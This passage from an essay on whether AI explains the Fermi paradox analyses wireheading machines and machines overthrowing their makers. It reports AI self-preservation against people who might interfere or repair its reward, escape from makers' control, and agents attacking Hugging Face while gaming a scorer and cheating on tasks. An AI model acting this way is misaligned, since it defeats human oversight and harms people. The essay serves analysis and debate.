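1 + g(1 − h) + [g(1 − h)]² + … = 1 / (1 − g(1 − h))

Suppose the machine could cut h from 0.001 to 0.000001 by working on its defences, but would have to go without reward while it worked. The last column of the table gives the longest interruption that would be worth it if h stayed at 0.001 until the work was done.

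| g | Value when h = 0.001 | Value when h = 0.000001 | Longest interruption worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 8 steps |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,901 | about 2,170 steps |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 6,900 steps |

An impatient machine gains little from safety, since even perfect safety would raise its total only to 100. It may behave much as Bach expected. For a completely patient machine, the value is 1/h, so halving the danger doubles the value, however small the danger already is. If the machine can reward itself while it works, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent can, it loses no reward by protecting itself, so even an impatient machine would have some reason to do so.

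Even an AI that only rewards itself has survival and resources as instrumental goals, because resources are useful for protection. The Conversation reports Bostrom's conjecture that an AI addicted to its own reward might devote all its cunning to "reducing the risk of future disruption". It might act against people if it thought there was any chance they would interfere.

Concern with a score has already led AI agents to act in the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the program that scored them worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and could pass only by cheating. The attack doesn't show whether they valued the score for its own sake,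 but their interest in it made them more active rather than less.

A self-rewarding machine might still be invisible from other stars. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent looking for a safe place to use the box could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate. Hiding would be consistent with the silence. They also argue that an agent whose only goal is survival will stop exploring in some environments, because it has learned that trying new things can be fatal and never finds out whether the danger has passed. Such a machine might stay in one place, such as deep inside a dead moon.

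Caring about the distant future also requires a g extremely close to 1. If each step is a year and g is 0.99999, a reward a million years away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a reward today. A machine like this would protect itself against wars and asteroids, but it would hardly care that its star will die in a few billion years. Backup copies at other stars make sense for a civilisation that values its knowledge, but they might not appeal to this machine. If it values only its own signal, it gains nothing from a copy's reward.

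Such a machine may still have a motive to leave home. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes the interaction between expansion beyond Earth and control of the reward signal as ambiguous. Expansion could give an AI less reason to fight people on Earth, but it would also make human control more indirect. If a machine feared that its makers would repair its reward system, it might value the distance because it weakens their control. It would then have no need to go on to the next star unless it feared pursuit.

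### Lazy machines

The Lebowski theorem depends on the word "harder", because it assumes that a superintelligent AI prefers easy tasks. But Ring and Orseau's agents choose actions by their reward, regardless of effort. They use the delusion box because it gives them more reward than doing the intended task, and they would work tirelessly to defend it if that gave them even more. Self-reward leads to idleness only if the AI also has a separate preference for avoiding effort.

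*Can we just make it lazy?* argues that even a lazy AI would be dangerous. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and his fellow researcher Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. The article argues that companies have little reason to build lazy AI, because users want their requests met, and that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any trait reliably. Even if someone succeeded, it argues, the AI could create a much harder-working mind and hand over all its work, as a lazy person would if there were an easy way to do so. It could also "cure" its own laziness if there were an easy enough way.

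The reader who imagined the chessboards also observes that people would switch off an AI within days if it hacked its reward directly. If it first built a second AI to keep its reward at the maximum, it could enjoy itself until the Sun burned out. The first AI would then be harmless, but the one guarding it might not be, because it would have no shortcut to reward to distract it.

The argument shows that lazy machines could build energetic ones, but not that they usually would. A harder-working mind could become a rival, and checking that it was safe could take a lot of effort, so a lazy but prudent machine might decide not to build one. But laziness explains the Fermi paradox only if nearly every such machine makes that choice every time, over a very long period in which delegating may become easier.

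### Those who abstain

In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) considered whether wireheading could explain the Fermi paradox, and thought the explanation would probably fail because of natural selection. People differ in how easily they become addicted. Most have no interest in trying opiates, even if they know how to get them. Humans who take cocaine can stop to eat and sleep, whereas rats with unlimited access apparently cannot. If some minds resist rewarding themselves directly, perhaps because they follow rules about what they ought to do instead of seeking rewards, those minds will keep reproducing. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that this may be why animals in nature are well protected against hacking their own rewards, because any species that could do it may have died out.

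Selection could be quick on a galactic timescale. Suppose that only one machine in a million abstains from rewarding itself, that the rest stop copying themselves, and that the abstainers double in number every century. After 20 doublings, or 2,000 years, there would be about as many abstainers as there were machines at the start, all descended from machines that preferred doing things to feeling satisfied.

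Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that resistant minds might not have time to spread, because new technology could make self-reward so easy to get and so strong that a society would collapse first. They point out that availability strongly affects how much people consume, and that nearly everyone would sometimes feel the urge to press a button that gave an instant burst of reward. But they think wireheading alone is unlikely to cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time.

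Their objection has less force if one AI runs the whole civilisation. Selection needs a population whose members differ, so it can't act on a single machine that never makes altered copies of itself. A patient self-rewarder would have a reason to remain the only AI, because an ambitious new one might want the energy that runs its reward system. It could prevent anyone in its own civilisation from building one, but it would have no such control over the machines of other civilisations. It would have to expand first to stop them from expanding.

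## Machine descendants with no urge to expand

Machines might also stay home because they never had any urge to leave. Three recent explanations of the Fermi paradox depend on this idea but give different reasons for it. Martin Rees and Mario Livio think that machines escape the natural selection that made living things expansionist. The mathematician Daniel Vallström thinks that selection would make machines cooperative and easily satisfied. Darren Dougan, of the Big Questions Institute in Sydney, thinks that machines will never be more than tools.

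### Quiet, contemplative lives

Rees and Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of organic brains but not of computers. Human brains may already be close to those limits. Machines may overtake people within a century or two and then last for billions of years. Organic intelligence would then be a brief phase, and any aliens we detect would probably be electronic. They might not live on planets, because they would need no water or air and might prefer weightlessness for building very large structures.

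Rees and Livio give reasons for all of this, but they mostly just assert the step that matters for the Fermi paradox, that evolution after humans will not involve natural selection. Without it, they say, machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. They don't explain why natural selection would stop. Engineers choose which AI systems to copy today, but nobody would be choosing among machines that had been building their own successors around distant stars for a million years.

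Machines could have reasons to expand even without natural selection. Rees and Livio's argument removes one reason to expect expansion, but it explains the silence only if almost every machine civilisation stays at home. Rees and Livio also say that we won't be able to fathom the machines' motives, in which case we can hardly be confident that the machines would all be quiet. However, they claim only that the machines may be contemplative, and they recommend looking for alien artefacts in the Solar System and for Dyson spheres, structures that would capture much of a star's light.

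Rees and Livio also deny that machines' long lives make the paradox much worse. But a long life gives a civilisation more time to change its mind, as Hart's Vegans might have done. Even if a machine civilisation had only a one-in-a-billion chance of starting to expand in any given year, it would have a 63% chance of starting within a billion years.

### Cooperation and diminishing returns

Vallström (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, assumes that evolution applies to AI, so his explanation of why machines stay at home is incompatible with Rees and Livio's. He explains morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do. He also assumes that extra material resources bring smaller and smaller benefits. He infers that there may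 be no incentive to colonise whole galaxies.

A simple model shows how far diminishing returns could restrain a machine. Suppose that the benefit of owning n stars is the natural logarithm of n, so that each doubling adds the same amount, and that each new star costs c to settle. The nth star adds a benefit of about 1/n, so expansion stops being worthwhile when

n = 1/c

If c is 0.001, the machine stops at about 1,000 stars. If c is a trillionth, it runs out of stars in the Galaxy before it reaches its limit. Diminishing returns therefore limit expansion without preventing it, and the limit depends on the resources needed to expand. With Tipler's self-replicating probes, the machine would need very few.

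A limit of 1,000 stars could still explain why no civilisation has reached the Solar System. If 1,000 civilisations each stopped there, they would occupy a million of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars, and the Sun would very probably not be among them. This explanation has an advantage over those that require every civilisation to stay at home, but it works only if every civilisation's returns diminish. A machine that wants as many happy lives as possible gains as much from its millionth star as from its first. Diminishing returns also apply only to a machine that already has a star, so they would not apply to a copy it made to live elsewhere, because the copy's star would be its first.

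Pressure to cooperate wouldn't obviously stop machines from expanding either. Ants and humans are among the most cooperative animals, and both have spread over most of the Earth's land. Cooperative machines might leave inhabited planets alone, but they would have nobody to cooperate with in an empty star system.

Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, describes an earlier version of the paper, in which Vallström gives three reasons why evolution need not favour rapid reproduction:

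- Creatures on a surface take up room, so later generations have to travel further to find space, which slows their spread. This is true, but Hart's estimate already assumes a frontier moving at a steady speed, and doesn't need exponential growth.
- Breeding fast can be harmful when numbers outstrip resources. That matters in a crowded habitat, but it gives machines no reason to avoid empty stars.
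- Culture can reduce fertility. The number of human births peaked in 2012, and the population will probably begin to fall within a few generations. This shows that a species can stop multiplying as it becomes richer, but it is the recent history of only one species.

Vallström also suggested that "super-AIs" might prepare for the distant future by gathering galaxies into fewer, larger clusters, which astronomers might be able to detect. But these machines would have to work across millions of light-years to move galaxies, so they would have a reason to travel even if they did not want to own more.

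### Tools that outlast their users

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) starts from falling birth rates. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extended the trend and found that the average levels off at about 1.35 in the 2200s. Each generation would then be 64% as large as the one before (1.35/2.1). He also calculated what would happen if the average fell to 0.6, which he gives as South Korea's present level.

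| World population | Year, at 1.35 children per woman | Year, at 0.6 children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2549 | 2273 |
| 1 million | 2700 | 2327 |
| 10,000 | 3002 | 2434 |
| 1 | 3607 | 2647 |

Dougan expects the same decline in any alien species that is at the top of its food chain, has medicine that keeps infants alive, has contraception, and lives well enough that having young becomes a low priority. He supports the first three conditions with arguments about evolution and the likely course of technology. He calls the fourth the most controversial and supports it mainly by analogy with humans.

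His forecast also applies the average birth rate to everyone. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a community whose women have three children each, and that the children keep the custom. The community grows by 43% per generation while everyone else declines by 36%. If the world starts with 10 billion people, both groups number about 220 million after roughly 250 years, and from then on the total population rises. In reality, many children leave such communities, which could slow the recovery or prevent it. But low fertility could explain the Fermi paradox only if such communities failed in almost every species.

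Dougan recognises that a dwindling species might leave machines behind, and asks why we don't see them colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines will not become conscious but will remain tools, and that they will stop when the last of their makers dies because nobody will need them.

Dougan infers from the silence of the sky that machines do not become conscious, because he thinks conscious machines would have colonised the Galaxy. This inference works only if many civilisations have built advanced machines. If none has, the sky would be silent whether or not machines can be conscious. Even if the inference is sound, it doesn't show that unconscious machines stay at home, which Dougan needs to explain the silence. He asserts this without describing anything that would make them stop expanding.

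Machines don't need to be conscious to carry on with a task. A solar-powered lamp will come on every evening after its owner has died, until a part fails. How long a machine keeps working without people depends on whether it can collect energy and repair itself. A shrinking, ageing society would have a particularly good reason to build machines that can do both, because it would have few people to maintain them.

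A lack of consciousness might even help with colonisation. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that self-replicating probes would keep following their program without ever changing their minds or questioning their mission. Rees and Livio ask whether machines with superhuman abilities might lack any inner life, and think the posthuman future would be bleak if so, but they don't suggest that this would make the machines less capable.

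Even if an unconscious machine has no purposes of its own, it could carry out a purpose that someone had given it, and Dougan's main forecast leaves a million people alive in 2700 who could give it one. Dougan also suggests that a shrinking population might lose the innovators and workers it needs for interstellar expeditions. This is a better explanation than the lack of consciousness, because launching probes might take a lot of skilled work. But Dougan expects machines to take over much of the work that people do.

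### Selection among the stars

Even if most machine descendants did not expand, natural selection could turn the few that did into a majority. Machines that copy themselves could meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection without any of them wanting to outcompete the others.

Suppose that 1,000 machines each occupy one star, and only one of them sends out copies. In a version of Kowald's model without copying errors, probes advance 5 light-years every 1,000 years, so after 20,000 years they would have reached about 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. More than 90% of occupied stars would then hold that machine's descendants. Rees and Livio's description might therefore be wrong about most of the machines in existence, even if it fit the other 999 original machines.

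In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) also examined how selection would shape colonists' behaviour. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it. Given enough time, the colonists at the front will be those that can sustain the highest average speed, because slower ones fall behind. At the very front, colonies grow rapidly and launch many ships, but on average only one ship from each colony survives to found another.

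Hanson's model also allows for large quiet regions behind the front. Few colonists stay there, and those who do are hurrying to catch up, so they don't stop to send signals or build huge structures. They could leave many resources unused and pass by an occasional star system like ours. So expansion could be compatible with much of the silence. But the model implies that we should see a wall of colonisation at some distance, and perhaps debris closer to us. Hanson thought more work was needed to compare it with observations.

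Selection could also favour restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems. Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to colonise much of the Galaxy. These arguments are most plausible for civilisations that have not left home, because one spread over a hundred stars is much harder to destroy in a single disaster. A peaceful civilisation can also still expand, by settling empty stars without attacking anybody.

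How strongly selection would act on machines' values is uncertain. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that agents with very different values might all colonise space first, so as not to fall behind, and pursue their other aims later. It cites Carl Shulman's argument that a civilisation that wants to fill space with happy lives might expand nearly as fast as one that only wants to expand. If so, selection would favour pure expansionists only slightly. But this does not support Rees and Livio's argument, because contemplative machines could also claim the stars first, so as to have more energy and time for contemplation afterwards.

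Copying errors might stop the machines instead of helping them to evolve. In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works 5% less well than the one before, because imperfect machines build slightly worse ones. A probe's condition after n generations is

S(n) = 0.95^n

and copying fails once S falls to 0.1. This happens after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and take another 114,000 years over the next 100.

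Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this decay by making the copying more accurate, but thinks they would have no reason to. He argues that more accuracy would make each probe slower to build, and that living beings care little about results thousands of years after their deaths. This makes sense for short-lived builders, but machines that expect to last a billion years could well want probes that never wear out. Every probe in a generation also has the same quality in the model. If some were better made than others, they would leave more descendants, and selection might slow or stop the decay. Ellery argues that probes could copy their instructions accurately enough to keep errors from building up, and would then keep spreading as long as they made copies faster than they failed.

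Copying errors might also produce probes that prey on other probes. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) applies the mathematics of animal populations to such probes. According to *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a large copying error could produce probes that no longer recognise related probes and treat them as raw material. But its model shows that the predators would not remove enough of their prey to explain the paradox, and the predators would also be spreading through the Galaxy.

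### A single machine in charge

Selection cannot act if one coordinated system controls all the machines and forbids them to vary, just as it cannot act on a lone self-rewarding machine. Hanson (2008) argues that the personalities of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An AI that gained complete control of a civilisation could coordinate more closely than any human government, and might keep the same policy for a very long time.

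A single dominant AI that keeps to a small territory could also stop its makers from expanding. If the machines had no urge to expand but no power over their makers, we would still need to explain why the makers never launched obedient probes of their own.

A machine civilisation would also have a reason to keep its territory small, because it could lose control of distant colonies. Parts of a system that spans the Solar System can exchange messages within hours, but an exchange with a colony 100 light-years away takes 200 years. In that time the colony could change its aims or build weapons. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* makes this argument about a world government, which might ban interstellar colonisation because it could not regulate distant colonies. An AI with almost any goal might fear the same loss of control, so this motive could be common to many civilisations. That makes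 it a more promising explanation for the Fermi paradox than a taste for contemplation.

The ban would leave the civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded. A ruler might ignore a danger that could be a billion years away, but any ruler that took it seriously would have a reason to send out at least some probes. Ivliev expects rational machines to expand quietly rather than not at all.

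The ruler would also have to prevent variation at home. Suppose it replaces its hardware every century for a billion years, or 10 million times. If each replacement has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a machine that escapes and spreads, the ruler has about a 90% chance of success. For 1,000 civilisations to have the same chance of all succeeding, the risk per replacement must be 1 in 100 billion. Error checking might achieve this. A majority vote among three stored copies fails only if at least two have the same fault. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a particular fault, the chance of that happening is about 3 in a trillion.

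But machines can also change by learning, and error checking doesn't prevent that. A ruler that never let itself reach a new conclusion about expansion would have to restrict what it thought about. That would be odd for a machine devoted to contemplation, and it might leave the ruler less able to handle surprises.

A ruler with good control at home also has less reason to stay there, because if it can make faithful copies of itself, it has less to fear from a colony. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe, so that rules could hold even where a distant government could not punish offenders. Fear of losing control explains the silence only if rulers can control everything at home for a billion years but do not trust a copy of themselves at the next star. This is possible, because a ruler can inspect and repair a nearby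 machine much more easily than a distant one. But it would have to be true of nearly every civilisation's ruler, however good its technology became.

### After the makers have gone

There is little reason to expect a machine that took control by force to become passive afterwards. To overpower its makers, it would have to plan ahead, gather resources and remove anyone in its way, all of which would also help it expand. If it destroyed its makers because they might switch it off, it would have a similar reason to treat other civilisations as threats.

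Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all advanced machines are ambitious and half are passive, and that 60% of the ambitious ones overthrow their makers but only 10% of the passive ones do, perhaps by accident. Then only one in seven of the machines that overthrow their makers is passive. An explanation in which machines seize power and then do not expand for a billion years therefore requires a combination of traits that is probably uncommon.

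A machine could be hostile to its makers without having any urge to expand, just as many animals fight fiercely for one territory and never try to take a second. It might want only to be left alone, and remove its makers because only they disturbed it. It might still send probes to watch for new threats, but it would not need to settle every star.

The objection fails altogether if the machines replace their makers peacefully. People might gradually hand over their affairs because machines manage them better, or the population might dwindle as Dougan predicts. The machines would then take over without aggression, so we couldn't infer ambition from their success. The falling birth rates Dougan predicts therefore support Rees and Livio's quiet machines better than his own claim that the machines would stop.

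But even machines with no urge to expand would still have the tasks their makers gave them. Kowald thinks that self-replicating probes could grow out of ordinary industry in small, profitable steps, from remote-controlled machines that build a base on the Moon to mining machines that make their own spare parts from asteroids. If the makers told even one of these machines to find new deposits and build more miners, and then died out without cancelling the task, the machine could eventually continue it at another star.

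## AI that finds expansion not worth the cost

Machines that were able and free to expand might still conclude that it wasn't worth doing. According to *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, more than half of the several dozen known explanations of the paradox depend on assumptions about how civilisations act. Many of these assume a shared taste, such as a love of contemplation, but it is hard to see why distant species would all have the same one. Good reasoning is a more promising common cause, because if expansion is a bad investment, any competent AI might recognise that, whoever built it.

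### The rational adviser

Sergey Popov made this case in May 2026 in *Troitsky Variant*, a Russian science newspaper. According to Ivliev's account of the article, Popov argued that civilisations become too complex for people to plan their strategy unaided, so they delegate more and more of it to AI, which makes their decisions more rational. A civilisation that wanted to spread through the Galaxy mainly for prestige, romance or other irrational reasons would then drop the plan.

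The history of human space travel gives this some support. The United States landed people on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, largely to outdo the Soviet Union, and stopped soon after winning. An adviser interested only in the science might have recommended sending robots from the start, because they cost less.

In a 1988 book chapter, which Ivliev also summarises, the astronomer Rudolf Albrecht had already suggested that the technology needed to go into space might change people's reasons for going, so he did not expect expansion simply to repeat the history of the conquistadors or the American frontier. He treated technology as a continuation of evolution that lets people gather knowledge about their surroundings without encoding it in their genes, though that knowledge can outgrow what any one person can understand or control. He expected computers and AI to become central to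 expansion into space, with humans at risk of becoming passengers in systems they had created. Albrecht's claim about motives is weaker than Popov's, since the new motives might be stronger than the old ones.

Popov's argument doesn't justify the step from "rational" to "uninterested in prestige". Rationality usually means choosing good means to one's ends, so being rational doesn't by itself make wanting glory a mistake. An adviser could tell a glory-seeking ruler how to get it with the fewest resources. That might still rule out settling other stars, because a ship travelling at 1% of light speed takes 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light-years away, and a human sponsor would be long dead before anyone could admire the colony. But people can also win prestige from the launch itself. If launching a probe takes very few resources, even a small amount of glory could make it worthwhile.

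### Backups instead of empires

Ivliev (2026) replied to Popov's article in a preprint five weeks later. He agrees that AI might end flags, heroic crews and empires, but argues that an AI serving a civilisation that values its survival or its knowledge would have good reason to send small, uncrewed probes to other stars as backups.

The probes would carry archives and instruments, and perhaps genomes or embryos from which machines could later restore living things. They might also provide reserve computers for long projects, or keep options open. Some people had such motives long before AI. Ivliev mentions Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian rocketry pioneer, who regarded spreading life through the cosmos as a duty rather than an imperial ambition.

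Ivliev thinks at least some civilisations would send backups once they reached what he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself beyond the home planet. This requires AI that can manage projects for very long periods without supervision, robots that build and repair things from local materials, computers that last for centuries, and a way to launch probes to the stars. He guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years away, but says nobody can predict this with confidence.

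Expansion of this kind would be hard to detect even if nobody was trying to hide. Small probes that hibernate most of the time give off little heat and seldom transmit. A civilisation that didn't want to disturb planets with life might watch them from a nearby airless moon.

Ivliev's "quiet expansion filter" is mainly the claim that no old, stable civilisation reached the threshold in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached the Solar System. He therefore concludes that visitors are absent because such civilisations are rare, not that quiet probes surround us. He uses quiet expansion only to explain why a successful civilisation need not have built anything visible across the Galaxy.

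### What a probe costs

Ivliev's case depends on backups requiring few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed, or 3 million metres per second, has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)², or 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. Most of his other estimates are also sound, though two are somewhat generous.

| Quantity | Ivliev's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed | 12.5 GWh | 12.5 GWh |
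| Time for 1 km² of solar collector in space to supply it | A few hours | 9 hours if perfectly efficient, 31 hours at 30% efficiency |
| Energy of the same probe at 10% of light speed | About 10¹⁵ joules | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules |
| Time to cross 100,000 light-years at 1% of light speed | About 10 million years | 10 million years |

One launch a year would need an average of 1.4 megawatts, about what one large wind turbine produces. The crossing takes a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

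These figures leave out some of the hardest parts. A probe that didn't slow down would cover the width of the Earth's orbit in 28 hours and fly on into empty space, where it would be little use as a backup. Braking needs fuel or equipment, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars. Ten kilograms may also be far too little for a machine that has to land, mine and build. But even a 100-tonne probe would need only 10,000 times as much energy. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts, the low end of Ivliev's range for one that commands the energy of a whole planet, could supply that in 45 seconds. Energy therefore seems unlikely to put off a rational adviser.

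### When a backup is worth having

The units don't match in Ivliev's condition for sending backups, pV > c. The left side multiplies p, the risk of catastrophe per billion years, by V, the value of survival, while c is a fraction of the energy budget, so comparing them is like asking whether £5 a year is more than 3%. A fuller version, for small probabilities, also allows for backups that fail or do harm:

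T × (pr − d) × V > c × B

where p and V are as before, and

- T is the length of the programme, in billions of years;
- r is the share of the expected loss that the backups would prevent;
- d is the chance per billion years that the probes themselves cause an equally bad catastrophe;
- c is the share of the civilisation's energy over that time that the probes use;
- B is the value of what all that energy could otherwise achieve, in the same units as V.

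Suppose T is 1, V equals B, p is 10%, and backups would prevent only 1% of the loss. If 10¹⁶ watts are available and one 10-kilogram probe is launched each year, c is about one part in 7 billion. If the probes are harmless, the benefit is still about 7 million times the cost, so Ivliev's argument holds even if backups hardly ever work.

It is much more sensitive to danger. Here pr is 0.001, so if the probes have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per billion years of destroying their makers, the bracket is negative and sending them is a mistake. Caring more about survival doesn't change this, because V multiplies both the danger and the benefit. Ivliev says that a civilisation would have reason to put everything into computing at home only if it faced no risk of catastrophe or placed no value on the long term. The fuller condition adds a third possible reason, which is that the civilisation thinks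 the probes are at least as dangerous as the disasters they guard against. This gives Popov a better argument than the one about prestige, because an adviser who cared only about survival could reject expansion for this reason.

The probes might copy themselves out of control, grow into rivals, or reveal where their makers live. Ellery describes the Dark Forest hypothesis, in which civilisations keep quiet for fear that more advanced ones would exterminate them. Someone who held this view would worry about a hostile civilisation getting hold of a probe.

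The value of r depends on the type of disaster. An archive at another star would survive an asteroid impact at home or the death of the home star. It would help less against a flaw in the civilisation's AI, because a backup running the same software would have the same flaw. Ivliev counts AI failures among the risks that make backups worthwhile, but they may be among the risks that backups protect against least.

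Survival also requires only a limited number of backups. If each has an independent 50% chance of lasting as long as needed, the chance of losing all ten out of ten is less than 1 in 1,000. A civilisation that only wanted to survive might stop after a few dozen stars, though one that was also curious about other worlds could go much further.

### Copies that do not stop

Sagan and Newman feared that runaway probes would infect the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that this risk is a reason to avoid only unlimited copying. A civilisation could send probes that don't copy themselves, or allow a limited number of copies, with local checks and conditions under which a probe must stop.

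In Ivliev's example, the makers send probes to about 10,000 nearby stars. Each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, until there are between a million and a billion after a few million years. Ivliev calls this bounded growth, but the number of probes grows exponentially and only the instruction to stop limits it. If one faulty probe and its descendants kept copying themselves, 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion probes, or about one for every star in the Galaxy on the lower estimates.

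Ivliev proposes that the makers keep the power to shut down any probe. However, a command to a probe 5,000 light-years away takes 5,000 years to arrive, and it would be useless if a fault had damaged the part that obeys commands. Checks built into the probes would act much faster, but they would have to work in every copy.

Probes that cannot copy themselves avoid this danger, but few would come here. Suppose 1,000 civilisations are scattered at random among 100 billion stars, and each sends one probe to each of its 10,000 nearest stars. The chance that any of these probes targets the Sun is only about 1 in 10,000. Stars drift past one another, typically at tens of kilometres a second, so a civilisation that kept sending probes to new neighbours for a billion years might reach 10 million stars, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 10. Many civilisations could therefore be past Ivliev's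 threshold and making sensible backups without any of their probes having reached us. His conclusion that such civilisations are rare depends on at least some of them using the more dangerous self-copying probes, or sending probes long after they had enough backups to be safe.

### What the silence shows

Ivliev argues that the absence of artefacts in the Solar System is informative whether expansion is loud or quiet. But how informative it is depends on whether people would have found the artefacts if they were there. Suppose you think it equally likely that old probes are in the Solar System and that they are not. Let D be the chance that the searches so far would have found them. After those searches find nothing, the probability that probes are here is

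(1 − D) / (2 − D)

This is 9% if D is 90%, but 49.7% if D is 1%, in which case the searches provide almost no evidence. Ivliev expects small and mostly inactive probes, which suggests a low value of D. He himself warns that quiet expansion may be hard to tell apart from no expansion.

Ivliev lists four possible reasons why we haven't found any probes: no civilisation past the threshold arose near enough, such civilisations spread more thinly than expected, their probes are here but too faint to detect, or social and ethical constraints stop all of them from sending any. He prefers the first because it needs no secrecy, coordination or universal restraint. He objects that hidden probes could explain the silence only if every old civilisation kept its probes below the limits of detection and avoided large-scale use of resources. This is a good objection to the idea that aliens are deliberately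 hiding, but a weaker one to his own theory, in which probes would be hard to see because they are small and mostly dormant. Civilisations could also spread thinly without coordinating if a few dozen backups are enough.

The lack of loud civilisations is better evidence for his conclusion. Ivliev points out to Popov that advanced civilisations need not share the same goals, but some of those goals would favour loud expansion. Ellery cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that we lose about 100 trillion potential human lives for each second we delay colonising our local supercluster of galaxies. An AI advising someone who wanted as many lives as possible would recommend filling the stars quickly, and the results might be visible from a great distance. Suppose 50 civilisations reached the point where we could see them, and each had a 10% chance of expanding in this way. The chance that none did would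 be only 0.5%.

Astronomers have looked for such civilisations by searching for their waste heat. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no Dyson spheres, though dust around young stars and red giants can look similar. Ivliev cites a survey of data from a third satellite, WISE, which found no obvious cases of galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into heat.

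These results support Ivliev's belief that civilisations past the threshold are rare, if their goals vary as much as he thinks. If all of them were quiet, we could infer little from the missing heat about how many there are. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* concludes from his theory that a galaxy without such heat need not be empty, because its successful civilisations may be living quietly.

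### Searching the Solar System

Searches for artefacts could make the absence of probes more informative. In 1983 Robert Freitas argued that such searches would complement the search for radio signals. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner later suggested checking spacecraft images of the Moon for technology that humans had not put there, which would be decisive evidence. Ivliev recommends searching asteroids, stable orbits and the Trojan regions, where asteroids share a planet's path around the Sun.

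Small probes would be easy to miss. The sharpest images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show about half a metre per pixel, so a 10-kilogram probe might fill one pixel or less. Dust and impacts could also have buried it over millions of years.

A mine or factory would leave more to find. Ellery thinks asteroid processing would be difficult to distinguish from natural changes, but he considers the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing. He suggests that a probe could use local materials to build a nuclear reactor there, modelled on Magnox, an early British design. Such a reactor would leave unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137, two isotopes that form when products of nuclear fission decay. All three isotopes last for billions of years, so chemists might detect the ratios in lunar samples long after the reactor had become unrecognisable. But impacts would gradually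 mix the material with ordinary soil, so chemists might have to sample close to the original site.

Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, where only a technologically advanced species could find it, in return for the resources the probe used. He thinks the obvious gift would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything, including a copy of itself. This idea is much more speculative, because it assumes that the probe's makers expected someone to come along later and believed in compensating them. The makers would also have to be less worried than Sagan and Newman about leaving a self-replicating machine with strangers.

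If careful searches of the Moon and other stable places found nothing, that would be the strongest evidence against probes that copy themselves from star to star, because those should have reached almost everywhere. It would be much weaker evidence against civilisations that sent a few backups to the nearest stars, since most of them would never have sent one here.

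## Civilisations that wait for a colder universe

An ambitious civilisation can also look idle if it is saving its resources for later, and an outside observer could not tell it from one with no plans. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that ancient civilisations are saving in this way. Unlike machines that lack drive, these civilisations would already have taken control of a huge amount of matter. They would now be waiting for the universe to cool, so that the same energy would allow far more computing. The paper calls this aestivation, the biological term for an animal's sleep through a hot season.

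The argument holds even if civilisations do not value computing for its own sake. One might want as many happy minds as possible and another as much knowledge as possible, but both goals would take a great deal of information processing, which makes computing an instrumental goal for both.

### The price of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this always gives off some heat. The minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is

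E = kT ln 2

where

- E is the heat in joules;
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin;
- T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat, in kelvins above absolute zero;
- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

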